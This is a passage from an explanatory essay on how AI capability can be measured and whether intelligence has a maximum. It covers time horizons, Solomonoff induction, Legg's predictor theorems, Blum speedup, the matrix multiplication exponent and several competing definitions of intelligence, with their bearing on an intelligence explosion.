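| 80% | 2 hours | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes | 21 minutes |

A scores twice as high as B on the usual measure, but B is better for anyone who needs reliable work. Such reversals may be uncommon among real models. Nguyen and Fithian found that on 11 of 12 measures, giving every model the same β, which makes reversals impossible, predicted new results better than giving each model its own.

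The size of a lead still depends on the threshold. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which have 50% horizons of 293 and 719 minutes. The newer model's horizon is about 2.5 times as long at 50% but only about 1.4 times as long at 80%. If the 50% horizon measured capability, this one update would have been a larger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

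Equal ratios of time need not be equal steps in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis suggests that the time people need rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. If so, horizons that double at a steady rate could reflect ability that improves by a constant amount each year.

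How much work gets done in an hour also depends on who is doing it. Lewis reports that METR's engineers were about ten times faster than hired testers at tasks from METR's own code. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if the testers were systematically faster or slower by as much as individuals typically differ. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

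The choice of tasks matters even more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at 80% success, the time horizon estimated from METR's data is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Models also do worse on tasks that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

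The unit doesn't work for tasks that people can't do. Lewis asks how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915. If that physicist would never have discovered it, a machine that did would have a lead that no finite number of hours could measure.

### People, odds and handicaps

Hours can also measure how much more one model helps people than another. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours trying to make an AI training script run faster. Those who used Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those who used Claude Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This ratio has a clear meaning, but it applies only to one task and one level of performance. If the Fable 5 group had taken three hours to match the other group's four-hour result, the speed-up at that level would have been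 only 1.3 times.

The number of people needed to match a system and the number of hours they would need to work can give different answers about which system is further ahead of humans. Suppose one system translates 1,000 pages in an hour, which would take one translator 250 hours, and another completes a proof in an hour that would take one mathematician 100 hours. The translation system is further ahead by hours of work. But 250 translators could match it by taking four pages each, while even a very large group of mathematicians might be unable to finish the proof in an hour, because each step depends on the one before. The proof system would then be further ahead by number of people.

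Ord treats the odds of winning a game as a ratio of the players' strengths. Lewis points out that this method fails when one side never loses. The best chess programs would not lose to a human in any number of games, so their odds of winning have no finite value. Yet few people would call them infinitely better at chess, partly because they win by avoiding the blunders that humans make. Similarly, odds of 1,000 to 1 in a coding contest don't make the winner 1,000 times better at coding.

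A handicap can restore a finite answer. The stronger player gives up pieces or thinking time until the two players are evenly matched, and the size of the handicap measures the lead. But the result depends on the kind of handicap. Suppose chess program A usually beats program B from the normal starting position. A chooses moves that work best against perfect replies, while B aims for confusing positions where people make mistakes. A human champion might be an even match for A when A starts without a pawn, but for B only when B starts without a knight. B can then give a human the larger handicap, even though A usually wins when the programs play each other. If the handicap were time instead, a champion with hours to think about each move might see through B's traps, and A could be ahead again.

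### Comparisons that have an answer

| Claim | Does it have a definite answer? |
|---|---|
| This program plays better chess than any human | Yes |
| This machine greatly outperforms humans in virtually all of these domains | Yes, apart from borderline cases, once somebody lists the domains and says what counts as "greatly" |
| This machine does the job in a tenth of the time that a professional takes | Yes, for that job and that quality of work |
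| This machine is further above humans than humans are above chimpanzees | Not without a scale on which distances have meaning |
| This machine is ten times as intelligent as a human | Not without a ratio scale of intelligence, which nobody has justified |

Some gaps can be compared even without units. If machine A does better than machine B in every domain, and B does better than humans in every domain, then A is further ahead of humans than B is. This is true on every scale that preserves the order, because the distance from humans to A includes the distance from humans to B. The same reasoning applies to a third machine that beats A in every domain. But the order alone doesn't determine whether the steps between these machines are growing or shrinking.

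## Why there is no best computable predictor

If one machine beats another in every domain, a third might beat both, and a fourth might beat all three. Mathematicians have proved that for at least one ability, prediction, such a series never has to end, because every prediction program can be improved on. The proof is easiest to follow when it starts with an ideal predictor that no computer can run.

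### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a way to predict any sequence of 0s and 1s that a program could print. His method, now called Solomonoff induction, gives every program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits. It discards a program as soon as its output contradicts the symbols seen so far. The weights of the remaining programs determine the probability of the next symbol.

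Suppose only three programs exist. A 3-bit program prints 0 forever, a 5-bit program repeats 01, and a 7-bit program repeats 0001. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/128. The symbols 000 rule out the 5-bit program, so the next symbol is 1 with probability (1/128) / (1/8 + 1/128), or about 6%. If a 1 appears, only the 7-bit program is left, and every later prediction is right.

The method learns very quickly even when it considers all programs. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) explains that its total error is at most the number of bits a teacher would need to tell it the truth. Under the logarithmic rule, it loses at most 7 points in total on a sequence with a 7-bit program, however long the sequence runs.

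No computer can carry out the method exactly, because some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another, and no general procedure can identify all of them. A computer can approximate the method by running more and more programs for longer and longer, updating its estimate of the next symbol's probability as it goes. The estimates converge to the right value, but they can rise or fall along the way, so nobody can tell how close the current estimate is.

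### The sequence that does the opposite

In 1963 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no method of prediction can both be computable and eventually detect every computable pattern. He had set these as the two conditions for a universal method of prediction while criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction.

Shane Legg gave a simple version of the argument in his 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* Given any program that predicts the next symbol from the previous symbols, we can build a sequence by repeatedly running the program on the sequence so far and appending the opposite of its prediction. The program is wrong every time, yet the sequence is computable because this procedure computes it.

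Here are three simple predictors, each of which guesses 0 until it has enough symbols to copy from:

| Predictor | Sequence on which it is always wrong |
|---|---|
| Copy the last symbol | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 … |
| Copy the symbol two places back | 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 … |
| Copy the symbol four places back | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 … |

A predictor learns a sequence if it makes no mistakes from some point on. A predictor that copies the term two places back learns the sequence in the first row, one that copies from four places back learns the sequences in the first two rows, and one that copies from eight places back learns all three. This series of predictors has no end, and each one learns everything the earlier ones learn and more.

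Any predictor can be improved in the same way. The new version predicts the old one's opposite sequence for as long as the symbols match it, and returns to the old method at the first mismatch. It learns every sequence the old version learned, plus one more. But if the first symbol doesn't match, the new version makes a mistake that the old one would have avoided, so it doesn't dominate the old one in how many mistakes it makes. The no-free-lunch theorems would lead one to expect this.

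Predicting with probabilities doesn't help. The opposite sequence then always continues with a symbol to which the predictor gave 50% or less, so the predictor does no better than someone who says 50% every time. Anyone with a copy of a language model could similarly write a text in which the model gives every next word a low probability.

### Legg's theorems on powerful predictors

No computable predictor learns every computable sequence, but one might still learn all the simple ones. Legg proved that a predictor that learns every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. Any predictor fails on the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of its prediction. A program can generate that sequence by running the predictor and reversing each answer, so it is only slightly longer than the predictor's own program. If the reversal adds 50 bits,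 a predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to 10,000 bits must be at least 9,950 bits long.

Predictors not much longer than this do exist. Suppose h of the programs up to n bits long print forever. A predictor with h built in can run all the programs up to that length side by side, wait until h of them have printed enough symbols, and copy one whose output matches the sequence so far. Programs that later stop printing may mislead it at first, but only a finite number of times. For n = 10,000, storing h takes about 10,030 bits. But no general procedure computes h, so the proof that such predictors exist doesn't show how to build them.

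A sequence can be complex without being hard to learn. A million coin tosses followed by 0s forever has a complexity of about a million bits, but a program that always predicts 0 learns it. The sequences that only complex predictors can learn are extremely slow to compute. Legg describes one short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. For the 100th symbol, that many steps would take about 40,000 years on a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second.

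The problem returns when computing time is limited, so the theorem doesn't only concern sequences that nobody will ever meet. The short predictor is hopelessly slow, since it runs every program up to n bits long before it predicts the next symbol. Practical predictors have to be fast, and a sequence made of the opposite of a fast predictor's answers takes hardly any longer to compute than the answers themselves.

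Legg also proved that, beyond some value of n, nobody can prove that any particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If someone had such a proof for n = 1,000,000, a short program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one about this n, and print the predictor it concerns. The search program might need 1,000 bits for the rules of proof and a few more to state n, so it would describe the predictor in about 1,000 bits. This is a contradiction, because the predictor's complexity must be about a million bits.

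Legg puts the threshold for ordinary systems of mathematics at around n = 1,000. He concludes that developing very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. That seems right for this guarantee, but researchers can still prove weaker guarantees, as he did for his short, slow predictor.

### Relaxing the demand for computability

Weakening Putnam's computability condition does not avoid his argument, as the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg explains in *Solomonoff induction*. Solomonoff induction meets Putnam's condition about patterns and fails only the one about computability, but a computer can approximate its probabilities in the limit. One could therefore relax the computability condition to accept every predictor that can be approximated this way. The universal method would then have to match all of these predictors as well, and Putnam's argument applies to them as before.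 Sterkenburg shows that relaxing the condition further leads to the same result at every level.

Another response is to treat Solomonoff induction as an ideal and build programs that approximate it, for example by stopping every calculation after a fixed number of steps. Any such program loses the guarantee of learning every computable pattern, which was the reason for choosing this ideal. Closeness to the ideal is also a poor way to rank programs because, as Sterkenburg points out, any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of reference machine and cut-off. A scale of machine intelligence with AIXI at the top has the same problem, since AIXI predicts the results of its actions in much the same way as Solomonoff induction.

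### Functions with no fastest program

Some tasks have no best program even though many programs do them perfectly. Manuel Blum, an American computer scientist, proved in 1967 that for some functions, every program can be replaced by a far faster one. *Favorite Theorems* (2005), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes a problem for which any program that takes t steps can be replaced by one that takes log t. If a program takes 2^65,536 steps on some very large input, a second program might take 65,536, and a third 16. The number of steps on one input can't keep falling, so each new program may be faster only from some larger input onwards.

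Asperti's *The Speedup Theorem in a Primitive Recursive Framework* describes how to construct such a function. The construction goes through a numbered list of all programs and gives each a time limit, with longer limits for programs near the top of the list. If a program produces an output within its limit, the construction gives the function a different value on that input and crosses the program off. Any program that computes the function must therefore be slow.

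Most of the work in computing the function goes into checking the programs near the top of the list, because they have the longest limits. But each program is crossed off only once, so the first 1,000 programs affect only a few values. A program that stored those values in a table and skipped the first 1,000 checks would be faster, and one that did the same for the first 2,000 would be faster still.

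No general procedure can produce the table, because none can determine whether a program still on the list will ever be crossed off. Faster programs can also be enormously longer. Helm and Young (1971) proved in *On size vs. efficiency for programs admitting speed-ups* that for some functions the increase in length must grow more rapidly than any computable function.

The blog post *asymptotes in asymptotics* (2023) calls the problem in Blum's proof "entirely unnatural (but well-defined)", and Blum found other problems that no program can speed up much. There is some evidence that speedup is more than a curiosity. *Recursive Baire Classification and Speedable Functions* (Calude, Istrate and Zimand, 1992) uses methods from topology to show that the set of functions with Blum's property is not "small". This is weaker than it sounds, because the set of functions that equal 0 from some point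 on is not small by the same test, and those functions are trivial to compute. The paper's stronger result is that the set is "large" if the rival program has to be faster only on infinitely many inputs, rather than on nearly all. Neither result shows that the problems people want to solve have this property.

### Levin's search and Hutter's algorithm

For problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number, a single program is nearly as fast as any other, apart from a constant factor. The mathematician Leonid Levin published such a program in 1973. It runs all programs at once, gives a program of ℓ bits a share 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time, and checks every answer that comes out. If the best program is 20 bits long, Levin's search takes at most about a million times as long as running that program and checking its answer. If it is 100 bits long, the factor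 is about 10^30. The factor does not depend on the size of the input, and computer scientists often ignore such constants when they compare algorithms.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, extended the idea to problems whose answers are not easy to check. His algorithm does three jobs at once:

- It spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs, looking for proofs that some program solves the problem within a stated time.
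- It spends another 10% working out what those time limits are for the input it has been given.
- It spends the remaining 80% running whichever program currently has the lowest limit.

For any program with such a proof and a time limit t(x) on input x, the algorithm's own time is at most

5 · t(x) + d · (time needed to calculate t(x)) + c

where c and d don't depend on the input. A factor of 5 is small, but c is not. If the shortest proof is 1,000 bits long, c includes a factor of 40 × 2^1,001, which is more than 10^302. An algorithm can thus be nearly unbeatable on large enough inputs and still never finish a job that anyone gives it.

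This doesn't contradict Blum, because Hutter's algorithm ignores programs that nobody can prove correct. Hutter also shows that, among provably correct programs, the fastest is one of the shortest, apart from constant factors and added constants. So Helm and Young's ever longer programs can keep bringing large gains only when there is no proof that they are correct.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

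Hutter's own example was multiplying two matrices, square tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. The school method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 other researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The exponent can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

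OpenAI proved in 2026 that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the two halves of the result. In October OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that methods can get as close to 9/4 as one likes. In November it published a proof that none can do better, and it has formalised the value of the exponent in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Several mathematicians have since found their own proofs of the October result, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) writes out an algorithm.

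| Exponent | Operations for n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|
| 3 (school method) | 1,000 billion |
| 2.81 (Strassen) | 170 billion |
| 2.371 (best in 2024) | 3 billion |
| 2.25 (the true exponent) | 1 billion |
| 2 (the value many expected) | 0.1 billion |

The November proof also shows that, for every n, any general arithmetic method for multiplying two n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 10,000, that is 500 million. Greater intelligence can't reduce this minimum, though a more intelligent machine might notice a shortcut for a particular pair of matrices or find that a job doesn't require multiplying them at all.

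Even matrix multiplication may have no best algorithm. Coppersmith and Winograd (1982) proved in *On the Asymptotic Complexity of Matrix Multiplication* that for any given algorithm there is a better one, so no single algorithm reaches the exponent. Their result covers fixed schemes, like Strassen's, that a program applies repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks. The exponents of such schemes can get ever closer to a known limit of 2.25, whereas Blum's functions allow one enormous speedup after another.

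### From endless improvement to unbounded intelligence

The prediction results rule out a program that learns every computable pattern. They also show that some changes to a predictor are improvements on any scale that respects dominance, because the new predictor learns everything the old one did and more.

However, predictors can improve in different directions. Copying from two places back learns 101010… but not 110110…, and copying from three places back does the reverse. Which predictor is better depends on how much each sequence counts. But a program that follows whichever of the two has made fewer mistakes so far learns both sequences. The same method works for any two predictors, so different improvements can always be combined in one program, though it has to contain and run both predictors.

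A real computer with a fixed amount of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so on any test that gives each program a score, at least one of them has the highest score. Endless improvement therefore requires memory that can grow without limit.

Many of the improvements are also useless in practice. Learning its predecessor's opposite sequence doesn't help a predictor forecast the weather or design a medicine. The sequence would matter against a rival who has a copy of the predictor, for example in a game where one player tries to guess whether the other has chosen heads or tails. But a player can defend against such a rival by choosing at random. Nobody can guess a fair random choice more than half the time on average, so greater intelligence soon stops helping in this game.

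Endless improvement does not make a score unbounded, since a score can rise forever without reaching 1, as in 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. A predictor's score could behave like this if it were the total weight of the sequences the predictor learns, with all the weights adding up to 1. Counting the sequences instead would not give an unbounded scale, because even a predictor that just copies the last symbol learns infinitely many.

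## What different definitions imply about a maximum

Whether an endless series of better predictors has a limit depends on how they are scored. Similarly, whether intelligence in general has a maximum depends on how it is defined. For each definition, we need to ask whether it implies a maximum, what sets that maximum, and whether a real machine could reach it.

A definition of intelligence can meet the usual standards for a good definition whether or not it implies a maximum. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six definitions, including IQ, success at collecting rewards and efficiency at learning. Chen judges them by four criteria that Carnap proposed for replacing a vague everyday concept with a scientific one: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness for research and simplicity. None of the four requires a maximum or rules one out. Chen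 proposes that intelligence combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from those predictions. Predictions can't be more than perfectly accurate, but the benefit from them may have no maximum. For example, there is no obvious limit to the profit someone could make from a perfect weather forecast.

### Perfect play

Hutter begins his case for a maximum in *Can Intelligence Explode?* with noughts and crosses. In a world that contained only this game, intelligence would mean winning or, failing that, drawing. Programs easily learn to play perfectly by playing against themselves, and after that, faster computers could not make them more intelligent.

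Chess has a perfect strategy too, which is to follow every line of play to the end of the game and pick the move with the best guaranteed result. No existing computer could finish this calculation, so chess programs can approach the maximum but not reach it this way. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* cites an estimate that the universe can hold at most 10^120 bits of information, or 10^90 without counting gravity. A table listing the best move for every legal position would fit within these limits for chess, which has about 10^45 positions, but not for Go, which has about 10^170.

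Some games can be played perfectly by following a short rule instead of looking up each position in a table. In one such game, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winning strategy is to leave the opponent a multiple of four. This rule works for a pile of 10^200 counters, although a table of its positions wouldn't fit in the universe. Go may have no such rule, but that doesn't follow from the number of positions alone.

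The Legg-Hutter score extends the idea from one game to all computable environments. The maximum depends on the choice of reference machine and is achieved by AIXI, which no computer can run. Programs exist that score arbitrarily close to this maximum. The total reward in any environment is at most 1, so the rewards remaining after enough steps are tiny, and a program that copied AIXI's early choices from a table would score almost as well. If the environment could respond in two ways at each step, a table for the first 100 steps would need about 10^30 entries, and nobody has a general method for working out what they should be.

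### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky has proposed measuring how well a system steers by its optimisation power. One lists every possible outcome in the system's order of preference, counts those at least as good as the outcome it achieved, and calculates

optimisation power = log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good)

Optimisation power is measured in bits. A system that achieves the best of 1,024 outcomes has 10 bits, and one that only gets into the best quarter has 2. If the number of outcomes is finite, there is a maximum, and if a single outcome is best, that maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes.

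A Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, so solving it takes about 65 bits of optimisation power. A child who has memorised a method reaches this maximum, and no superintelligence could exceed it. Yudkowsky therefore suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used. Every arrangement can be solved in at most 20 turns, and some need all 20. On those, a perfect solver gets 3.3 bits per turn, about five times the 0.65 of a child who takes 100 turns. The structure of the cube still sets a maximum for this measure.

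The optimisation power needed to steer the whole universe is also limited. If the universe can hold at most 10^120 bits, it has at most 2^(10^120) distinguishable states, and choosing the best of them would take at most 10^120 bits of optimisation power. This limit is so far above anything humans do that it hardly restricts a forecast. Scores far below it depend on how people count outcomes. Turning on a lamp scores 1 bit if the outcomes are "on" and "off", but 2 bits if someone counts three different ways for the lamp to be off.

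### Learning and generalising

Chollet's definition of intelligence concerns learning rather than performance. Ord summarises it as capability per unit of input, where input can include training data, computing power and knowledge the system had from the start.

For a fixed task, this efficiency has a maximum because learning requires information. Suppose a learner must identify one of 1,024 equally likely rules from yes-or-no answers. Nine answers can distinguish only 512 rules, so no learner can be sure of succeeding with fewer than ten. A learner that needs 20 is half as efficient as the best possible one. A machine programmed with the right rule would need no answers, so its efficiency would be infinite if built-in knowledge didn't count as input.

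The maximum is harder to define across a wide range of tasks. One lesson may help with many of them, and someone has to decide how much computing power is equivalent to one training example. Ord points out that people would also have to agree on how to weight different capabilities.

Bennett derives a maximum for how well a learner can generalise from examples. It applies within a fixed "abstraction layer", which is roughly everything that a particular body or computer can register and do. If all tasks in that layer are equally likely, the best learner is the one described earlier, which chooses the least restrictive policy that fits its examples.

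Bennett also defines the usefulness of intelligence for a given task as the difference between the largest and smallest number of possibilities that a correct policy leaves open. If the correct policies leave open between 4 and 10 possibilities, the usefulness is 6. If only one policy is correct, the usefulness is 0, and the best learner has no advantage over any other learner that finds it. Intelligence is also useless for finding meaning in random noise, and Bennett doubts that making people more intelligent would improve their driving.

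Since an abstraction layer is normally finite, a machine could in principle find the best policy by checking every one. But 300 facts can form about 10^90 combinations, so in practice it would need a shortcut. A new sensor or a better computer changes the layer and can raise the maximum. Bennett concludes that artificial general intelligence will be safer but more limited than theorists have supposed. The result gives little support to that forecast, because it doesn't show how far below the maximum humans are.

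### The highest possible IQ

IQ has a maximum if testers convert ranks into scores on a normal curve, as they commonly do. The highest-ranked of 8 billion people would then be about 6.33 standard deviations above the average, which gives an IQ of 100 + 15 × 6.33, or about 195. With ten times as many people, the highest IQ would be only about 200. Test publishers couldn't measure such a score, because they compare people with groups of only thousands.

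If IQ is defined by rank, its maximum depends on the size of the population, not on the limits of thought. The top-ranked human would score about 195 and could become far better at every kind of question without gaining a point. A machine that joined the ranking and beat everyone would also score about 195, whether it was slightly better than the best human or could solve problems that no human ever will.

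If testers instead keep the raw marks and apply the IQ formula directly, 195 is no longer a limit. On a test where people average 50 marks with a standard deviation of 10, a machine that scored 1,000 would have an IQ of 1,525. The maximum IQ then depends on the number of marks available, which testers can raise by adding questions.

### Measures built to have no maximum

In 2011 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a measure based on a game between a predictor and an evader. In each round both choose 0 or 1 and then see each other's choice. The predictor wins the round if the choices match, and it learns the evader if it wins every round from some point on. Evaders belong to numbered levels, and each level allows them at least as much computing time as the one before. A predictor's score is the highest level at which it learns every evader (Alexander and Hibbard, *Measuring Intelligence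 and Growth Rate*, 2021).

For every level, some predictor reaches it. This predictor, like Legg's short, slow one, runs other programs within a time limit and copies one whose output has matched the evader's choices so far.

No finite score is therefore the highest, but the scale also has an infinite score for predictors that learn the evaders at every level. A single program can achieve this, but it needs a time limit that eventually exceeds every level's limit, such as one step more in round n than level n allows. All programs with an infinite score tie, even though some learn evaders that others don't, so the scale doesn't reflect every difference in ability.

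Real machines cannot climb the hierarchy indefinitely. Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* describes the game as an arms race in computing resources, in which a side always wins if it can simulate all its possible opponents. A predictor with fixed memory has a finite number of internal states, so an evader with a table of those states can track the predictor and do the opposite of what it predicts, with little computation per round. One level of the hierarchy contains such an evader for every fixed-memory predictor, so no such predictor can reach that level, however much memory it has. The endless levels above it therefore make no difference to any machine that people could build.

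Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, scores machines with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers comes ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. The machine sits in an empty room and spends eternity listing truths. Among these are statements that certain programs are names for ordinals:

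- A program that stops without printing anything names 0.
- Any other program of this kind prints programs that name ordinals, and it names the smallest ordinal above all of theirs. One that prints only the name of 0 therefore names 1.
- A program that prints names for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever names ω.

Under one definition, a machine's intelligence is the smallest ordinal at least as large as every ordinal it knows a name for. No machine is the most intelligent, because a program that prints all the names a machine knows is itself the name of a larger ordinal, and another machine could know that name. But some ordinals are too large for any program to name, and the smallest of these is an upper bound that no machine reaches.

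Alexander imagines a master machine that designs new machines forever, each significantly more intelligent than the last but all less intelligent than the master. If "significantly" means by at least one point, the new machines eventually pass every finite score, so the master can't have a finite score. On the ordinal scale, it can score ω. Finite scores also work if the new machines score 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and the master scores 1. They fail only if each machine must outscore the last by some minimum amount, and the order of the machines doesn't establish such a minimum.

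Although this scale has no highest score, Alexander uses it as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Suppose each machine knows the program of the machine it designs, and also knows that everything on the new machine's list of truths is correct. The designer can then name an ordinal larger than any the new machine can name, so the designer has the higher score. Scores must therefore fall from each machine to the next, and ordinals can't keep falling forever. If a machine scores ω, for example, the machine it designs has a finite score, and if that score is a billion, at most a billion further steps are possible.

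The proof doesn't apply to a designer that lacks this guarantee. Companies train language models without knowing that everything the models will say is true, and a machine could train its successor the same way. The score also doesn't measure what a machine learns by observing the world.

A more recent definition has no maximum for a different reason. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes

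intelligence density = log₂(number of independent outputs) / length of the system's description in bits

A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log₂(100)/700, or about 0.01. A hypothetical program that multiplies numbers of any length might take up 1,000 bits. If nearly every one of the roughly 10^200 pairs of 100-digit numbers counts as an independent output, the program's density is about 0.66. For 1,000-digit numbers it is about 6.6. The program's density grows without limit as the numbers get longer, so in Choi's terms it knows multiplication, while the table has only memorised some answers.

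This helps distinguish a general method from a list of answers, but it is not evidence that minds can become ever more intelligent. The program is the same in both calculations, and only the questions have become longer. For questions of any given length, the length of the shortest correct program determines the maximum density.

### The smartest program for a fixed amount of computation

In the transcript *Is (Artificial) Intelligence Unbounded?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asks whether intelligence has an upper bound, and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano compares the question to asking whether strength has one. Christiano thinks there are arbitrarily smart ways of turning inputs into outputs, but that there is a smartest way for any fixed amount of computation. There are only finitely many ways to arrange 10^40 operations, so at least one of them must be the best by any given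 standard.

The argument is correct and works for any standard that ranks all the possibilities. It doesn't show how to find the best program, how much better that program is than existing ones, or what happens as computation increases. Extra computation soon stops helping in noughts and crosses, but a larger predictor can always learn more sequences.

Christiano also speculated that any particular goal has an optimal behaviour, and that intelligence has an upper bound in this sense. But finding that behaviour would almost certainly involve simulating every universe the machine might be in. This would take at least exponentially long, so no physical machine could reach the bound.

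### The room below the maximum

| What the definition measures | Maximum | What sets it | Can a real machine reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at noughts and crosses | Yes | Rules of the game | Yes |
| Success at chess | Yes | Rules of the game | Not by searching every line of play |
| Legg-Hutter score | Yes | Reference machine | Programs that come close exist, but nobody knows how to find them |
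| Optimisation power | Yes, if the outcomes are finite | Number of outcomes and ties for best | Yes, for some tasks |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | Yes, for a fixed task that requires some input | Information the task requires | Yes, in simple cases |
| Generalisation, according to Bennett | Yes, for a fixed abstraction layer | What the body or computer can register and do | In principle |
| IQ based on ranks | Yes, about 195 | Size of the population | Yes, by coming first |
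| Hibbard's levels | No highest finite score | – | Fixed-memory machines all stay below one level |
| Ordinals, according to Alexander | No, but there is an upper bound | Ordinals that programs can name | No |
| Intelligence density, according to Choi | Only for problems of a fixed size | Length of the shortest correct program | Yes, if someone finds that program |

A maximum seems to rule out an intelligence explosion. Hutter draws this conclusion from the Legg-Hutter score, but only "at face value", and gives two reasons why it may be wrong.

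Humans may be far below the maximum, in which case people could see what looked to them like an intelligence explosion, even though it would eventually end. Hutter doubts that humans are already close to the best possible at achieving their goals, though he can't rule it out. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, and he sees no reason why the series should stop just above humans. If it did stop there, the most advanced machines would differ from people mainly in speed and in how much information they had. People could then record what the machines did, play it back in slow motion and understand it.

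The other reason is that a tiny lead may decide the outcome, as in a race won by a fraction of a second. The Legg-Hutter score makes tiny differences likely. An environment whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long has a weight of about 10^−301, so mastering it adds almost nothing to the score, however much that matters to those who live there. An ability that helps in many environments adds more, but the total still can't exceed 1.

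Small advantages also accumulate. A player who has a 51% chance of winning each point wins a match of 10,001 points about 98% of the time. This doesn't work in noughts and crosses, where a superintelligence could never beat a child who plays perfectly. Ord adds that even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could lose a game whose rules favoured the other side.

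For predictions, the distance to the maximum therefore matters more than whether a maximum exists. Suppose capability follows the S-shaped curve described earlier and doubles every year while it is far below its maximum. If the maximum is a million times the present level, capability after 15 years is only about 3% lower than it would be with no maximum. If the maximum is twice the present level, the growth rate has already fallen to half its original value. The example assumes a measure with meaningful ratios, such as the number of calculations a machine does in an hour.

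Some other limit may also stop progress far below the maximum possible intelligence. Ord lists several candidates. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of its computing power. Training data contains little about many subjects, especially knowledge that people can't put into words. Energy is also a limit, because the Sun is only one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy and expanding to the others would be slow. An intelligence explosion could also stall before any of these limits because of flaws in the AI that began it, so two explosions need not end at the same level.

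A scale with no maximum doesn't guarantee fast growth. Each generation of machines needs some time to build the next, and Ord doubts that this time can shrink to almost nothing. If every generation is 10% more capable than the last, capability roughly triples each year when a generation takes a month to build, but takes about 73 years to double when a generation takes ten years.
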